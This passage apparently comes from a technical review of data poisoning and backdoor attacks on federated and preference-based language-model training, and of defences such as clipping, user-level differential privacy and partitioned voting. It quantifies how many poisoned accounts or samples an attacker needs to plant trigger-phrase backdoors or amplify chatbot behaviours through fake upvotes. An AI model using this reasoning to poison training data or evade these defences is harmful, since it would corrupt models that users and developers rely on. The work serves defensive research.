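The early federated studies express their thresholds as a share of participants, but *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* found that the number of poisoned samples mattered instead. The difference matters for a large service. Sun and colleagues consider ten million participants realistic for a system on mobile phones, and 1% of that would be 100,000 accounts. *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) criticises poisoning research for assuming unrealistic percentages of attackers, although it studies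 attempts to make a model worse in general, not backdoors. But if success depends on the number of poisoned contributions, a few hundred accounts might be enough however large the service is.

Part of the conflict comes from the design of the experiments. Sun and colleagues reduced the share of attackers from 3.3% to 0.33% while keeping the same 3,383 users. This also reduced the number of attackers, and how often they took part, by a factor of ten, so either the smaller share of attackers or the smaller number of poisoned updates could explain their result. To separate the two, they would have had to add honest users while keeping the number of poisoned updates the same.

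Averaging within rounds may explain more of it. Suppose an attacker controls k of N participants, and the server picks s of them in each of T rounds. The attacker's participants then take part about Tsk/N times in total. Each clipped update moves the averaged model by at most C/s, so the attacker's total push is at most

(Tsk/N) × (C/s) = TCk/N.

If the number of rounds is fixed, only the attackers' share of participants, k/N, matters. With 30 participants per round and 1,000 rounds, ten attackers would take part about 100 times in total if the system had 3,000 participants, but only about ten times if it had 30,000.

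In language-model training, by contrast, a larger dataset usually means more training steps. If the server kept training until it had used every participant once, it would need T = N/s rounds. The attacker's participants would then take part k times in total, and their total push would be at most kC/s, whatever their share of all participants. This explanation is an inference from the arithmetic, and it assumes that honest training doesn't undo the attacker's work between rounds.

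In one of their tests, Lian and colleagues compared four attackers who each sent one poisoned update with a single attacker who sent four. The single attacker's share of participants was a quarter as large, but after 100 further rounds of honest training, its success rate was within 6.1 percentage points of the group's. Lian and colleagues argue that researchers should report how many malicious updates reach the model, not only the percentage of attackers. The slow but successful attacks by Wang and colleagues also suggest that small contributions can build up.

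### When honest participants push back

The share can matter again if honest participants hold correct examples of whatever the attacker is targeting. Sun and colleagues deliberately gave some honest users correctly labelled sevens in the handwriting the attacker wanted the model to misread. The attack became harder as it targeted more people's handwriting, which they explain by saying that the model has more to learn and honest users have more examples with which to correct it.

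Wang and colleagues gave honest participants some of the attacker's rare images with the correct labels. The attack weakened in all five of their tasks as honest participants received more of these images, but it was still fairly strong when they held half of them.

A simple calculation shows how this produces a threshold. Suppose each attacker pushes the model towards the backdoor by C, and each honest participant pushes it back by a small amount h. The attackers make progress only if kC is greater than (N − k)h, which means that their share has to satisfy

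k/N > h / (C + h).

With C = 1 and h = 0.01, attackers need to control about 1% of participants, which is 100 out of 10,000 or 10,000 out of a million. Halving C to 0.5 raises the required share to about 2%, provided the honest participants' updates are short enough that the tighter limit doesn't clip them. Real training is more complicated because the size of each push changes as the model learns.

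If h is zero, there is no threshold, which was plausibly the case for the rare triggers in the language-model experiments. Bagdasaryan and colleagues saw signs of this in their word predictor, where backdoors with common trigger sentences faded faster than those with unusual ones. Most of the model's parameters were word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent each word, and each participant's update changed the embeddings only of words in that participant's data. If nobody else used the trigger words, the parameters that held the backdoor rarely changed. In their image classifier, a backdoor for green cars also faded sooner than one for cars in front of striped walls, perhaps because green cars were more similar to the honest participants' pictures.

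These explanations are compatible and together suggest that the number matters for a backdoor with an odd trigger phrase, while the share matters more for a claim about a popular product. Nobody has tested this by varying both the number of honest users and the amount of contrary evidence they provide. Differences between the models could also matter, since the federated experiments mostly trained small image classifiers or word predictors, while the language-model experiments used networks with hundreds of millions of parameters or more.

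### Direction and repetition

Clipping weakens only long updates, whatever their direction. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish updates that point in an unusual direction from those that are unusually long, and note that an attacker can also make a malicious update that looks ordinary in both respects. An attacker can use almost the whole length of an update of length 2 to strengthen the backdoor, while an honest participant's update of the same length reflects everything in that person's data and so may contribute very little to any one behaviour.

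The clipping limit also applies separately to each round, so an attacker can gain influence by participating repeatedly, just as with a count cap that resets. Making participants wait between rounds would slow down a single account, but each extra account would still get its own allowance.

Checking each update's direction would catch some of these attacks but can be unfair to unusual users. Wang and colleagues tested Krum, which keeps only the update closest to the others in each round. They gave ten honest participants correctly labelled pictures of Southwest planes, and Krum never selected any of their updates. A feedback service that rejected unusual gradients might likewise lose good ratings on uncommon subjects, whereas clipping lets these users contribute something.

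### Could clipping raise the number of poisoned samples an attack needs?

Clipping might still help by weakening each poisoned contribution, much as a lower learning rate does. In the fine-tuning experiments, a 16-fold cut in the learning rate raised the number of poisoned samples needed 4.5-fold. If clipping followed the same pattern, shrinking every poisoned gradient to a quarter of its length would roughly double the number needed, from 50 to a little over 100. This is a rough extrapolation from two learning rates on one model.

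The federated results offer some evidence that clipping makes attacks need more participants. Besides their own attack, Qin and colleagues tested an older one, A3FL, under the same two limits. With a limit of 1.0, one A3FL attacker out of 100 participants achieved a 99% success rate. Tightening the limit to 0.1 reduced this to 24%, and even five attackers reached only 79%. The tighter limit had little effect on their own attack, which suggests that a better-designed attack can avoid needing most of the extra participants.

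Clipping works better than a lower learning rate only if poisoned updates have larger norms than honest ones. Otherwise, the service has to shrink everyone's updates to weaken the attacker's. Raising the learning rate to make up for the slower training would also restore the poison's strength.

Wang and colleagues found that ordinary training on their poisoned data usually produced large updates, presumably because it pushed the model toward outputs it had been unlikely to give. In an upvote attack, however, the attacker rewards answers that the model itself generated, often ones it already gives about half the time, so the resulting gradients may be no larger than those from honest ratings. If so, a clipping limit that leaves most honest users' updates unchanged would also leave most poisoned updates unchanged.

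## What user-level differential privacy guarantees against poisoned accounts

Clipping limits the size of each account's update to the model, but it does not guarantee how the finished model will behave. If the service also adds enough random noise to the clipped updates, training satisfies user-level differential privacy. This limits how much a few accounts can change the probability of any behaviour, whatever the attacker does. The limit is useful when the privacy parameter ε is around 0.1 or lower, but nearly useless at many of the values companies use.

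### From one account to many

The definition of differential privacy compares two datasets that differ in one account. To deal with k accounts, we can change them one at a time. Let p₀ be the probability of some outcome without an attack, and let p₁, p₂ and so on be its probability after the attacker has changed one account, two accounts and so on. For the first account, the definition gives

p₁ ≤ e^ε × p₀ + δ.

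Applying it again for the second account gives

p₂ ≤ e^ε × p₁ + δ ≤ e^(2ε) × p₀ + (1 + e^ε) × δ.

After k accounts, the result is

p_k ≤ e^(kε) × p₀ + δ × (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1).

Under the group privacy rule, each additional poisoned account multiplies by e^ε the limit on how much more likely the accounts can make an outcome. The protection therefore weakens quickly as the number of accounts grows. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, ten accounts can make an outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely, and 50 accounts at most about 148 times as likely.

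### The fewest accounts an attacker needs

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, used this rule to limit what a poisoning attack can achieve. Their attacker knows the whole training set, the training algorithm and the type of noise, but can't predict the random numbers that the algorithm will draw. A cost function scores every possible model, with lower costs for models closer to what the attacker wants. J(D) is the average cost when the algorithm trains on dataset D. If δ = 0 and the attacker changes at most k items to produce a poisoned dataset D̃, then

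J(D̃) ≥ e^(−kε) × J(D) when costs are never negative, and

J(D̃) ≥ e^(kε) × J(D) when costs are never positive.

The second inequality is convenient for backdoors. Let a model's cost be its attack success rate with a minus sign. J is then minus the average success rate over all the random ways training could turn out, and the attacker can multiply that average by at most e^(kε). To multiply it by τ, the attacker therefore has to change at least

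k = ⌈ln(τ) / ε⌉

items. Ma and colleagues count training records, but with a user-level guarantee the same proof counts accounts.

Suppose a model shows some behaviour on 0.1% of test prompts and an attacker wants to raise this to 50%. Then τ is 500 and ln(500) is about 6.21. The table gives the minimum number of accounts for this case and for two other starting points.

| User-level ε (δ = 0) | From 0.1% to 50% | From 10% to 50% | From one in a million to 50% |
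|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 63 | 17 | 132 |
| 0.025 | 249 | 65 | 525 |

User-level differential privacy protects much less against poisoning that amplifies something a chatbot already does, such as recommending a certain painkiller in 10% of its answers, than against poisoning that introduces something it never does, such as answering in German after an odd phrase. This is unfortunate, because upvotes probably work best on existing behaviour.

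A small δ usually changes little. With ε = 0.025 and δ at one in a million, the minimum number of poisoned accounts needed to raise a behaviour's probability from 0.1% to 50% falls from 249 to 248. If the behaviour's probability starts at one in a million, the minimum falls from 525 to 377, because δ is then as large as the starting probability.

Ma and colleagues' first inequality limits how fast the attacker's chance of failure can shrink, so it helps when the attacker wants near-certain success. With ε = 0.1, an attacker needs at least 63 accounts to raise the success rate from 0.1% to 50%, and about as many again to reach 99.9%.

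All these figures are minimums. With ε = 0.1, an attacker with 62 accounts can't reach 50%, and one with 63 may also fall far short. To reach the limit, every account must have the worst effect the guarantee allows, all on the same behaviour. Ma and colleagues also designed attacks on two kinds of private learner, which worked once the attacker could change enough records but did less damage than the theory allows. The team took this as a sign that differential privacy may protect better than the theorem guarantees, though a stronger attack might reach the theoretical limit.

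### What deployed systems rule out

The best-documented large deployment is Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, which trains its word-prediction models by federated learning. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Advances in private training for production on-device language models*, report user-level ε values from 0.994 to 13.69 for more than 30 models, with δ at one in ten billion. Under the strongest of these guarantees, an attacker would need at least seven devices to raise a behaviour from 0.1% to 50%. The weakest guarantees only that the attacker needs at least one device, which is true of any attack, so it gives no protection against this one.

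Google achieved an ε of 0.994 with a model for Portuguese speakers in Brazil. More than 12,000 devices took part in each of 2,000 rounds, and no device could take part more than twice, so at least 12 million devices must have contributed, but the guarantee rules out the attack only for groups of six or fewer. The ε of Google's Spanish model for Spain fell from 8.9 to 5.37 and then to 3.42. This is real progress on privacy, but it raises the guaranteed minimum number of devices needed for the attack only from one to two.

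Gboard's training clips every update and averages thousands of them, and both steps make poisoning harder. But the published ε alone is not enough to show that an attack by ten devices would fail.

An ε also means little without its privacy unit, as *Practitioners’ Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025) stresses. *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy* includes a guarantee of ε = 2.64 that covers only one day of a user's data. For a user who is active every day for a week, the combined ε is about 18.5. Outsiders often can't check such details. *Differential Privacy Configurations Comparative Analysis* (2025) found that companies and governments use a wider range of ε values than academic researchers do, and that industry discloses too little about its settings.

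### When a larger population helps

Suppose a service publishes the average of one number from each of n accounts. It clips each number to the range from −C to C and adds noise from a Laplace distribution, a sharply peaked curve whose typical size is its scale s. Replacing one account can move the average by at most 2C/n, and dividing this sensitivity by the scale gives

ε = 2C / (ns).

If the service keeps the noise the same while the number of accounts n grows, ε shrinks and the minimum number of accounts an attacker needs grows in proportion to n. With C = 1 and s = 0.01, a 500-fold increase requires at least 32 accounts out of 1,000, 311 out of 10,000 or 3,108 out of 100,000, which is about 3% in each case.

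In this simple case an attacker can reach the minimum. Suppose a harmful decision follows whenever the published average of 10,000 accounts exceeds some threshold, which noise alone causes 0.1% of the time. The threshold must then be about 0.062 above the true average. To raise the probability to 50%, the attacker has to move the true average up to the threshold. Changing one account from −1 to 1 moves the average by 0.0002, so the attacker needs 311 such accounts, as the formula predicts.

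A larger population strengthens the guarantee only if the service uses it to lower ε. If the service keeps ε at 1 and uses the extra users to reduce the noise, the published average becomes more accurate, but the minimum stays at seven accounts, whether the service has ten thousand users or ten million. Gboard's developers do roughly the opposite. Xu and Zhang describe finding the most noise that still leaves a useful model, then adding devices to each round while keeping the ratio of noise to signal fixed, which lowers ε.

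### Why this fits the fixed-count experiments

In the fine-tuning experiments, the number of poisoned samples an attack needed barely changed as the clean data grew. This doesn't contradict the formula, because ordinary training adds no noise to hide the effect of a few accounts. Each account's effect on an average shrinks as others join, but a language model can learn to react strongly to a phrase that appears in only 90 of its 100,000 training records.

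The inequality also shows how small ε must be to rule out a known attack. GPT-3.5-turbo learned to switch language after at most 90 poisoned samples. Suppose each sample had come from a separate account, and that without them the model would have switched on 0.1% of triggered prompts. A rise to 80% is an 800-fold increase, and ln(800)/90 is about 0.074. A training procedure with a user-level ε below 0.074 and δ = 0 therefore couldn't have produced that rise from those accounts.

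A guarantee strong enough to block a small group of attackers also stops the model from learning much from an honest group of the same size. With ε = 0.025, a hundred experts who correct the model's answers about a rare disease can make the right answer at most about 12 times as likely. If the model would give that answer 1% of the time without their corrections, it would give it at most about 12% of the time with them.

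It is also much harder to get a small ε for a large model than for a single average. Suppose a service clips each account's gradient to a length of at most 1, averages the gradients of 1,000 accounts at each step, and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every parameter. Across 7 billion parameters, the noise has a total length of about 84, while the averaged gradient has a length of at most 1. Much of the noise may point in directions that hardly affect the model's answers, so training can still work, though less efficiently. Training also takes many steps, and the privacy loss accumulates with each one.

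Averaging over more accounts reduces the noise, which helps explain why the Brazilian model used 12,000 devices per round. But Gboard's private models are small. In *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025), Google's researchers write that training large language models on phones strains current federated systems. They use small private models to guide the creation of artificial training data for the larger ones. A chatbot company that already holds its users' ratings wouldn't have this hardware problem, but it would still have the noise.

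### How a cap turns a per-record guarantee into a per-account one

Many private training methods protect single records. For example, the guarantee for VaultGemma, Google's one-billion-parameter language model, is ε ≤ 2.0 for one sequence, which is a stretch of training text (Çelebi, 2025, *Google releases VaultGemma 1B with differential privacy*). Under that guarantee, an attacker would need at least four sequences to make an outcome 500 times more likely, and one person could have written all four.

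A count cap can fix this. If an account can add at most b records, adding the account is the same as adding up to b records one after another. By the group privacy rule, a guarantee of (ε, δ) per record then becomes a guarantee per account of

(bε, δ × (e^(bε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)).

With a cap of b = 10 records per account and ε = 0.1 per record, the per-account ε is 1 and δ grows about 16-fold. Replacing an existing account can count as twice as many changes as adding a new one.

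An attacker who adds new accounts needs at least ⌈ln(τ)/(bε)⌉ of them. For τ = 500, the attacker has to add at least 63 records, which takes seven accounts with a cap of ten, 63 with a cap of one, and a single account with no cap. The formula has the same form as the earlier one for count caps, ⌈M/b⌉, but M came from experiments with particular attacks, whereas ln(τ)/ε holds for every possible attack.

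Deriving a per-account guarantee from a per-record one works poorly when accounts contribute many records. With 250 records per account, an ε of 0.1 per record becomes 25 per account, which guarantees almost nothing. Clipping and adding noise by account from the start is usually better.

### How many attackers a trained model can tolerate

Xie, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, calculated how many malicious users a private image classifier could tolerate before a given prediction might change. Let F_A be the model's average confidence in its top answer over many random training runs, and F_B its average confidence in the runner-up. The prediction stays the same for any number of malicious users below

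K = (1 / 2ε) × ln[ (F_A(e^ε − 1) + δ) / (F_B(e^ε − 1) + δ) ].

When δ is zero, this simplifies to ln(F_A/F_B)/(2ε). The 2 appears because the attackers can lower confidence in the right answer while raising confidence in the wrong one.

Stronger privacy means a smaller ε, which raises K, but it also requires more noise, which reduces the model's confidence and lowers K. Suppose there are only two possible answers and δ is zero. With ε = 3 and confidences of 99% and 1%, K is 0.77, so the calculation doesn't guarantee the prediction against even one attacker. With ε = 0.5 and confidences of 95% and 5%, K is 2.9, which guarantees it against two. With ε = 0.1 and confidences of 55% and 45%, K is just over 1, which guarantees it against only one.

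The experiments showed the same pattern. On a simple task with 200 users, telling handwritten zeros from ones, the best result came at an ε of about 0.63, where the model was 97% accurate and the guarantee held for up to about four malicious users. The best ε was about 0.15 for telling planes from birds and about 0.22 for judging whether tweets were positive. In each case, the maximum is the largest number of malicious users for which at least some test predictions were guaranteed, so most predictions could tolerate fewer.

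Xie and colleagues also compared user-level and record-level privacy on the handwritten digits, at an ε of about 0.4 for each. The user-level guarantee covered up to about five malicious users, who together held roughly 1,250 records, though the paper reports a maximum of four users elsewhere. The record-level guarantee covered up to about 12 poisoned records. The comparison is rough because the two tests had different numbers of users, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a service worried about heavy contributors should protect whole accounts.

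Users in these experiments mostly had similar data. When Xie and colleagues made the data differ more between users, the model became less accurate and tolerated fewer attackers. People who rate chatbot answers differ widely in their interests and opinions, so the less favourable result probably applies to a feedback service.

The guarantee also applies to an average over training runs, not to any single model, so a service that trains and releases one model could by chance get one that is worse than the average. To estimate that average, the team trained up to 1,000 models, which is practical for a small image classifier but not for a chatbot. Each extra model also uses the private data again, which adds to the total ε. For planes and birds, guaranteeing predictions against four attackers with 80% confidence raised the total to 10.15.

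More privacy always helps by another measure in the same paper, the lowest loss an attacker can achieve. A very noisy model may be too inaccurate for many of its predictions to come with a guarantee, yet still be hard to steer towards a chosen backdoor. Xie and colleagues found that this limit was close to what real attacks achieved when there were few attackers, but far from it when there were many.

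### Noise added on users' own devices

In the methods described so far, the service adds the noise. In local differential privacy, each user's device adds noise before sending anything, so users don't have to trust the service with their data. But this makes poisoning easier, because an attacker can skip the noise.

*Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (Cheu, Smith and Ullman, 2019) uses randomised response, an old survey method, to explain the problem. Suppose 10,000 users each give an upvote, recorded as 1, or a downvote, recorded as −1. Each device reports the true vote 55% of the time and the opposite vote 45% of the time, which gives a local ε of about 0.2. The noise shrinks the average report to a tenth of the true average, so the company multiplies the result by ten.

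Correcting the average for the noise also multiplies the attacker's reports by ten. If 100 downvoters follow the procedure but pretend to have upvoted, they raise the estimate by about 0.02. If they skip the noise and always report 1, their average report rises from −0.1 to 1, and the estimate rises by 0.11. An attacker who can change 100 reports from −1 to 1 after the noise is added raises it by 0.2. In general, changing m of n reports in this way moves the estimate by 2m/(an), where a is the factor by which the noise shrinks the average (0.1 here).

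Stronger privacy gives the attacker more influence when devices add the noise, and less when the server adds it. Cheu and colleagues prove that some version of this problem affects every local method in which users send their reports without further exchanges with the server. The problem gets worse when there are many possible answers. When the server estimates how often people type each of d words, an attacker has roughly √d/ε times as much influence as someone who only lies about their data. With 10,000 words and ε = 1, the factor is about 100, so controlling around 1% of users could make the results useless. For averages of gradients, the factor is about 1/ε.

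Detecting fake users can help. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy*, look for statistical patterns that would be unlikely in reports from honest devices. In most of their tests against the leading attack, their method scored about 0.8 on a scale where 1 means finding every fake user with no false alarms, compared with about 0.3 for an earlier method. But a fake user who adds the noise correctly and lies only about the data looks the same as an honest one.

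Local noise is also a problem in federated learning. In *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy*, Wang, Tong and colleagues (2025) designed attacks that reduce the shared model's accuracy, including some in which malicious devices skip both clipping and noise. The attacks did serious damage even when the server tried to filter out unusual updates.

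Another approach has a trusted intermediary shuffle everyone's messages to hide who sent them, so each device needs to add very little noise. For a simple count, this reduces the error from about √n/ε to about 1/ε, as low as with central noise. But anonymity also protects attackers, and Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Defense against Poisoning Attacks under Shuffle-DP* that in one counting method a single attacker can add up to about n false messages unnoticed. Their defence arranges users in a tree of nested groups, runs the count for each group, and replaces any result that doesn't match the total of its subgroups. With one attacker, the error then grows only by a power of log n.

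A chatbot company can avoid these problems because it already receives its users' ratings in full and can clip them and add noise on its own servers. Attackers can then falsify only the ratings they submit.

### Training separate models on separate groups of accounts

A service can also get a guarantee without adding noise, by training many models on separate parts of the data and combining their predictions by vote. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) uses a hash function to assign each training record to one of many groups and trains one model per group. Adding or removing a record changes only one group, so it can change at most one vote.

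Suppose 1,000 models vote on a question and the right answer wins by 700 to 300. Each vote an attacker flips narrows the 400-vote gap by two, so the attacker has to flip the votes of 200 or 201 models to change the result, depending on how the system breaks ties.

Levine and Feizi divide the data by record, so one person with 200 records could affect 200 models. A feedback service could instead assign records by a hash of the account's identity, so that all of an account's records go to the same model. An attacker would then need at least about 200 accounts to do the same, however many records each one sent. Xie and colleagues mention a similar earlier federated defence that trains up to 500 models on different subsets of users.

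The attacker would probably need more than 200 accounts. If the service keeps the assignment secret, some accounts will share a group, and others will land in groups whose models already vote for the wrong answer. With random assignment, it takes about 340 accounts on average to reach 200 of the 700 models that vote correctly.

One account may also not be enough to turn a model. If each model needs about 50 poisoned samples, as simple backdoors did in fine-tuning, turning 200 models takes about 10,000 samples. With a cap of ten records per account, the attacker would need 1,000 accounts, compared with five for a single model. Needing a fixed number of samples per model therefore helps the defender here, because the attacker has to supply that number again for every model. However, only the minimum of about 200 accounts is guaranteed, and models trained on very little data might be easier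 to poison.

The guarantee also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger does not already work on models trained without poison, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes. The relevant votes are those the clean models would cast on a prompt containing the trigger, so a service that doesn't know the trigger can't measure the vote gap in advance.

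The main drawback is that each model sees only a small part of the data. Levine and Feizi split 60,000 images of handwritten digits among 3,000 models. For half of the test images, the models' vote was guaranteed to be correct despite 509 added or removed training images. The vote was 93% accurate, although the individual models were only 50% accurate. The method worked much worse on 50,000 small colour photographs. With 50 models, the vote was 70% accurate, and half of the predictions were guaranteed to be correct despite nine changes. With 250 models, accuracy fell to 56% and the number of changes fell to five. With 1,000 models, accuracy was only 45% even without an attack.

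Results were much better when the attacker could change only labels, because every model could then learn general features from all the unlabelled photographs and use its own group only for the labels. With 1,000 models, the vote was 89% accurate and half of the predictions withstood 392 changed labels. A feedback service is partly similar, because it starts from a language model already trained on a lot of other data. However, its users choose the prompts as well as the ratings, so the attacker controls more than labels.

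A larger population helps this defence. With twice as many accounts, a service can train twice as many models on the same amount of data each, and an attacker has to corrupt about twice as many of those models. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) propose that no defence can do much better. If the most efficient learning method needs n clean samples to get a prediction right, they conjecture that any defence trained on N samples can tolerate at most about N/n poisoned ones. They proved this for several simplified classification tasks. For a task that takes 1,000 clean samples to learn, the limit would be on the order of 1,000 poisoned samples in a million and 10,000 in ten million.

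The conjecture also suggests that using models that learn from less data would improve the defence. By varying how they altered the training images for each model, Wang, Levine and Feizi doubled the number of poisoned samples the vote could withstand on the colour photographs and tripled it on traffic signs, without losing accuracy. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) instead uses each record in several overlapping groups. One record can then affect several models, but there are also several times as many models, each trained on about as much data as before. Overall, the guarantees improve.

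Voting is harder to apply to a chatbot, because 1,000 models will rarely write the same sentence, and running all of them for every message would take a lot of computing power. It suits the reward model better, since 1,000 reward models can vote on which of two answers is preferable. The guarantee would then cover each comparison separately, but it wouldn't directly cover the chatbot, which learns from many thousands of comparisons. In some of those, the vote may be close enough for a few accounts to reverse.

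## Preference learning with user-level privacy

Privacy researchers have begun to design guarantees for training on people's preferences. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) presents AUP-RLHF, a method that protects all of one user's preferences together. It adds noise while training the reward model, which the team then uses to train a chatbot in the ordinary way. This later training doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee as long as it never uses the preferences again.

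### How AUP-RLHF combines a user's preferences

Suppose each of n users compares m pairs of answers. A frozen language model turns each answer into a list of d numbers, called features, and the reward model's score is a weighted sum of them. The probability that a user prefers answer A to answer B is then

1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B))).

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the logistic loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the user's actual choice.

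At each step, the program draws a random batch of users and averages each user's gradients, as user-level clipping does. Rather than clip the averages, it checks whether the users roughly agree, by counting how many users' averages lie within a distance τ of each user's own. If the typical count, after added noise, is below 80% of the batch, training stops. Otherwise, the program filters out outliers. It always drops a user who has less than half of the batch within 2τ, always keeps one who has at least two-thirds, and decides at random in between. Finally, it averages the remaining gradients and adds noise in proportion to τ.

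This can work with less noise than clipping because averages over many comparisons vary less. If users' comparisons are similar enough, their averages differ by an amount that shrinks as 1/√m, so τ can shrink too. Zhang and colleagues use clipping as a baseline. Its noise depends on the limit C, which they treat as a constant.

### Why stretching a per-record guarantee costs more

The simplest way to protect preferences is randomised response, which flips some of the labels at random. To protect a user with m labels, group privacy requires the service to divide ε by m. It then keeps each true label with probability e^(ε/m) / (1 + e^(ε/m)).

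With ε = 3 and one label per user, 95% of the labels stay correct. With 50 labels per user, only 51.5% do. Among one user's 50 labels, the correct ones outnumber the flipped ones by 1.5 on average, but chance typically shifts that difference by about 7. Under Zhang and colleagues' error bound, the reward model's error could be about 4.3 times as large with 50 labels per user as with one. A service using this method would do better to cap each user at one label and discard the other 49.

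AUP-RLHF adds noise after it has combined a user's comparisons, so extra comparisons help. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the errors due to privacy are at most

d√m / (√n × ε) for randomised response, and

d√d / (√m × n × ε) for AUP-RLHF.

Quadrupling the number of comparisons per user doubles the first bound, which is for randomised response, and halves the second. The second bound has an extra factor of √d, where d is the number of features, so randomised response could be better when there are few users and very many features. In the team's larger experiment, which had 1,800 users with 50 comparisons each, randomised response would need about 4.5 million features to be better.

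Zhang and colleagues also prove that no method with this guarantee can always do better than √d / (√m × n × ε). This lower bound is a factor of d below their upper bound, which assumes the simple kind of reward model described above and comparisons that cover every direction among the features.

### What AUP-RLHF cost in experiments

The team tested the method on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B, at ε = 3 and ε = 8. One task was to write positive film reviews, using IMDb data arranged as 2,500 users with ten comparisons each. The other was to summarise Reddit posts, using the 1,800 users already mentioned. Both tasks used small language models as reward models, with only the last layer trainable.

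AUP-RLHF beat the other private methods, but privacy still substantially reduced performance. At ε = 3, every privately trained summariser lost more often than it won against the model it started from, with GPT-4 as the judge. For Gemma, AUP-RLHF won 39% of these comparisons at ε = 3 and 63% at ε = 8.

The method's noise advantage over clipping also depended on ε. With 50 comparisons per user, the method needed noise of 0.19 at ε = 8, while clipping needed 0.75. At ε = 1, they needed almost the same amount, 2.43 and 2.40 respectively.

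The ε = 8 setting produced the better summariser but guarantees less protection against poisoning. By the group privacy bound, an attacker who wants to raise the rate of a behaviour from 0.1% to 50% needs at least three accounts at ε = 3, but might need only one at ε = 8.

More users could change this. The privacy error depends on n × ε. If the error follows the bound, a service with 144,000 users, 80 times as many as in the ε = 8 experiment, could match that experiment's error at ε = 0.1. An attacker would then need at least 63 accounts to cause the same change. This is a rough extrapolation from a theorem about simple reward models, but many chatbot services have far more than 144,000 users.

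### Adding noise only to the reward model

A guarantee that covers only preferences doesn't protect the conversation, which may include a user's medical history. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, protect the prompt, both answers and the preference, but only for one record at a time.

They also add noise only to the reward model, partly because its gradients are easier to control. If every answer's feature vector has norm at most L, every gradient has norm at most 2L, so clipping at 2L changes nothing. When a service trains the chatbot directly, computing the gradient involves dividing by the probability of an answer. The gradient can therefore be very large for unlikely answers, and clipping it distorts the training. Adding noise at both stages would also force the service to split its data or its privacy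 budget.

In Cho and Sun's language-model experiment, an unmodified chatbot writes N answers to each prompt, and the private reward model picks the one with the highest score. In one example, a user asked for a businessman's phone number. The system picked an invented number when it had two or four candidates, but a refusal when it had eight or more.

The experiments used Gemma-2B-IT and 32,000 training comparisons from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. On new comparisons, the reward model gave the human's preferred answer the higher score 58.9% of the time at ε = 0.5, 59.4% at ε = 1 and 59.7% at ε = 2. Private DPO scored about 52% at all three settings, and a method that added noise at both stages scored about 53%.

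The comparison isn't quite fair. For the other methods, Cho and Sun checked whether the chatbot gave the human's choice a higher total probability, a test that tends to favour short answers. Their reward model also had only 2,049 adjustable parameters, compared with the chatbots' 102,400, which may explain part of its advantage.

Their theory is more encouraging about large datasets. It bounds the loss in quality, again leaving out constants and logarithms, by

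ηd/n + ηd/(n²ε²),

where n is now the number of records and η controls how far the chatbot may move from its starting point. The second term is the cost of privacy, and it falls below the first once n exceeds about 1/ε². With a cap of ten records per account and ε = 0.01 per record, which gives 0.1 per account, that happens at around 10,000 records. The real number could be much larger because of the missing constants.

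### Private DPO that hides only the preference

In *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) got better results from DPO by protecting only which answer a user preferred in a single record. Their method, PrivDPO, treats the prompt and both answers as public.

This makes the noise much easier to add. If the text is fixed, reversing the preference changes DPO's gradient along only one line. The size of the push along that line depends on a number ψ between 0 and 1, which is larger when the model disagrees with the user. Reversing the preference changes ψ to ψ − 1. PrivDPO hides the difference by replacing ψ with

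ψ + 1/(e^ε − 1) with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1), and

ψ − 1 − 1/(e^ε − 1) otherwise.

With ε = 1 and ψ = 0.5, the new value is 1.08 in 73% of cases and −1.08 in the rest. The model sometimes takes a large step in the wrong direction, but the new value still averages 0.5.

Jiang and colleagues also used the HH dataset, with three models of about 3 billion parameters. Without privacy, the models favoured the human's choice in 62.5–66.2% of comparisons. PrivDPO lowered this rate by 1.2–2.7 percentage points at ε = 1 and by 5.1–5.6 points at ε = 0.5. The margin by which the models favoured the better answer fell further, by about half for Pythia-2.8B at ε = 1. Most results come from one training run each.

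When DPO protected the whole record with ordinary clipping and noise, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct reached only 55% at ε = 16, compared with 63.6% for PrivDPO at ε = 1. Training also took six times as long as with standard DPO.

### Clipping each user in a recommendation system

*AdaPrivate-TS* (Riyazat and Ukwatta, 2026) tests per-user clipping in a contextual bandit, a system that recommends items and learns from people's reactions. It multiplies each reaction by the item's features, sums the results for each user, and clips the sum to a maximum length C before adding noise.

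If a user has k interactions of length at most 1, the naive method needs enough noise to hide a length of k. Riyazat and Ukwatta set the cap C to √k, so for ten interactions the noise only has to hide a length of 3.2. This suits users with varied interests, because ten interactions in unrelated directions typically add up to a length of about √10. An attacker whose ten interactions all push in the same direction would lose about two-thirds of their total length.

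On simulated data with a user-level ε of 5, clipping kept 96.4% of the non-private system's performance at 10 interactions per user, while the naive method kept 90.6%. At 20 interactions, they kept 94.8% and 87.4%. However, another part of the paper reports that the naive method kept only 14.2% at the same ε and 10 interactions, and does not explain the difference, so the size of clipping's advantage is uncertain.

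The limit resets with each batch, as in federated learning, so an attacker who spreads ten interactions over ten batches could push with a total length of 10 instead of 3.2. The privacy calculation doesn't account for users who appear in several batches.

### Flipped labels and newly written prompts

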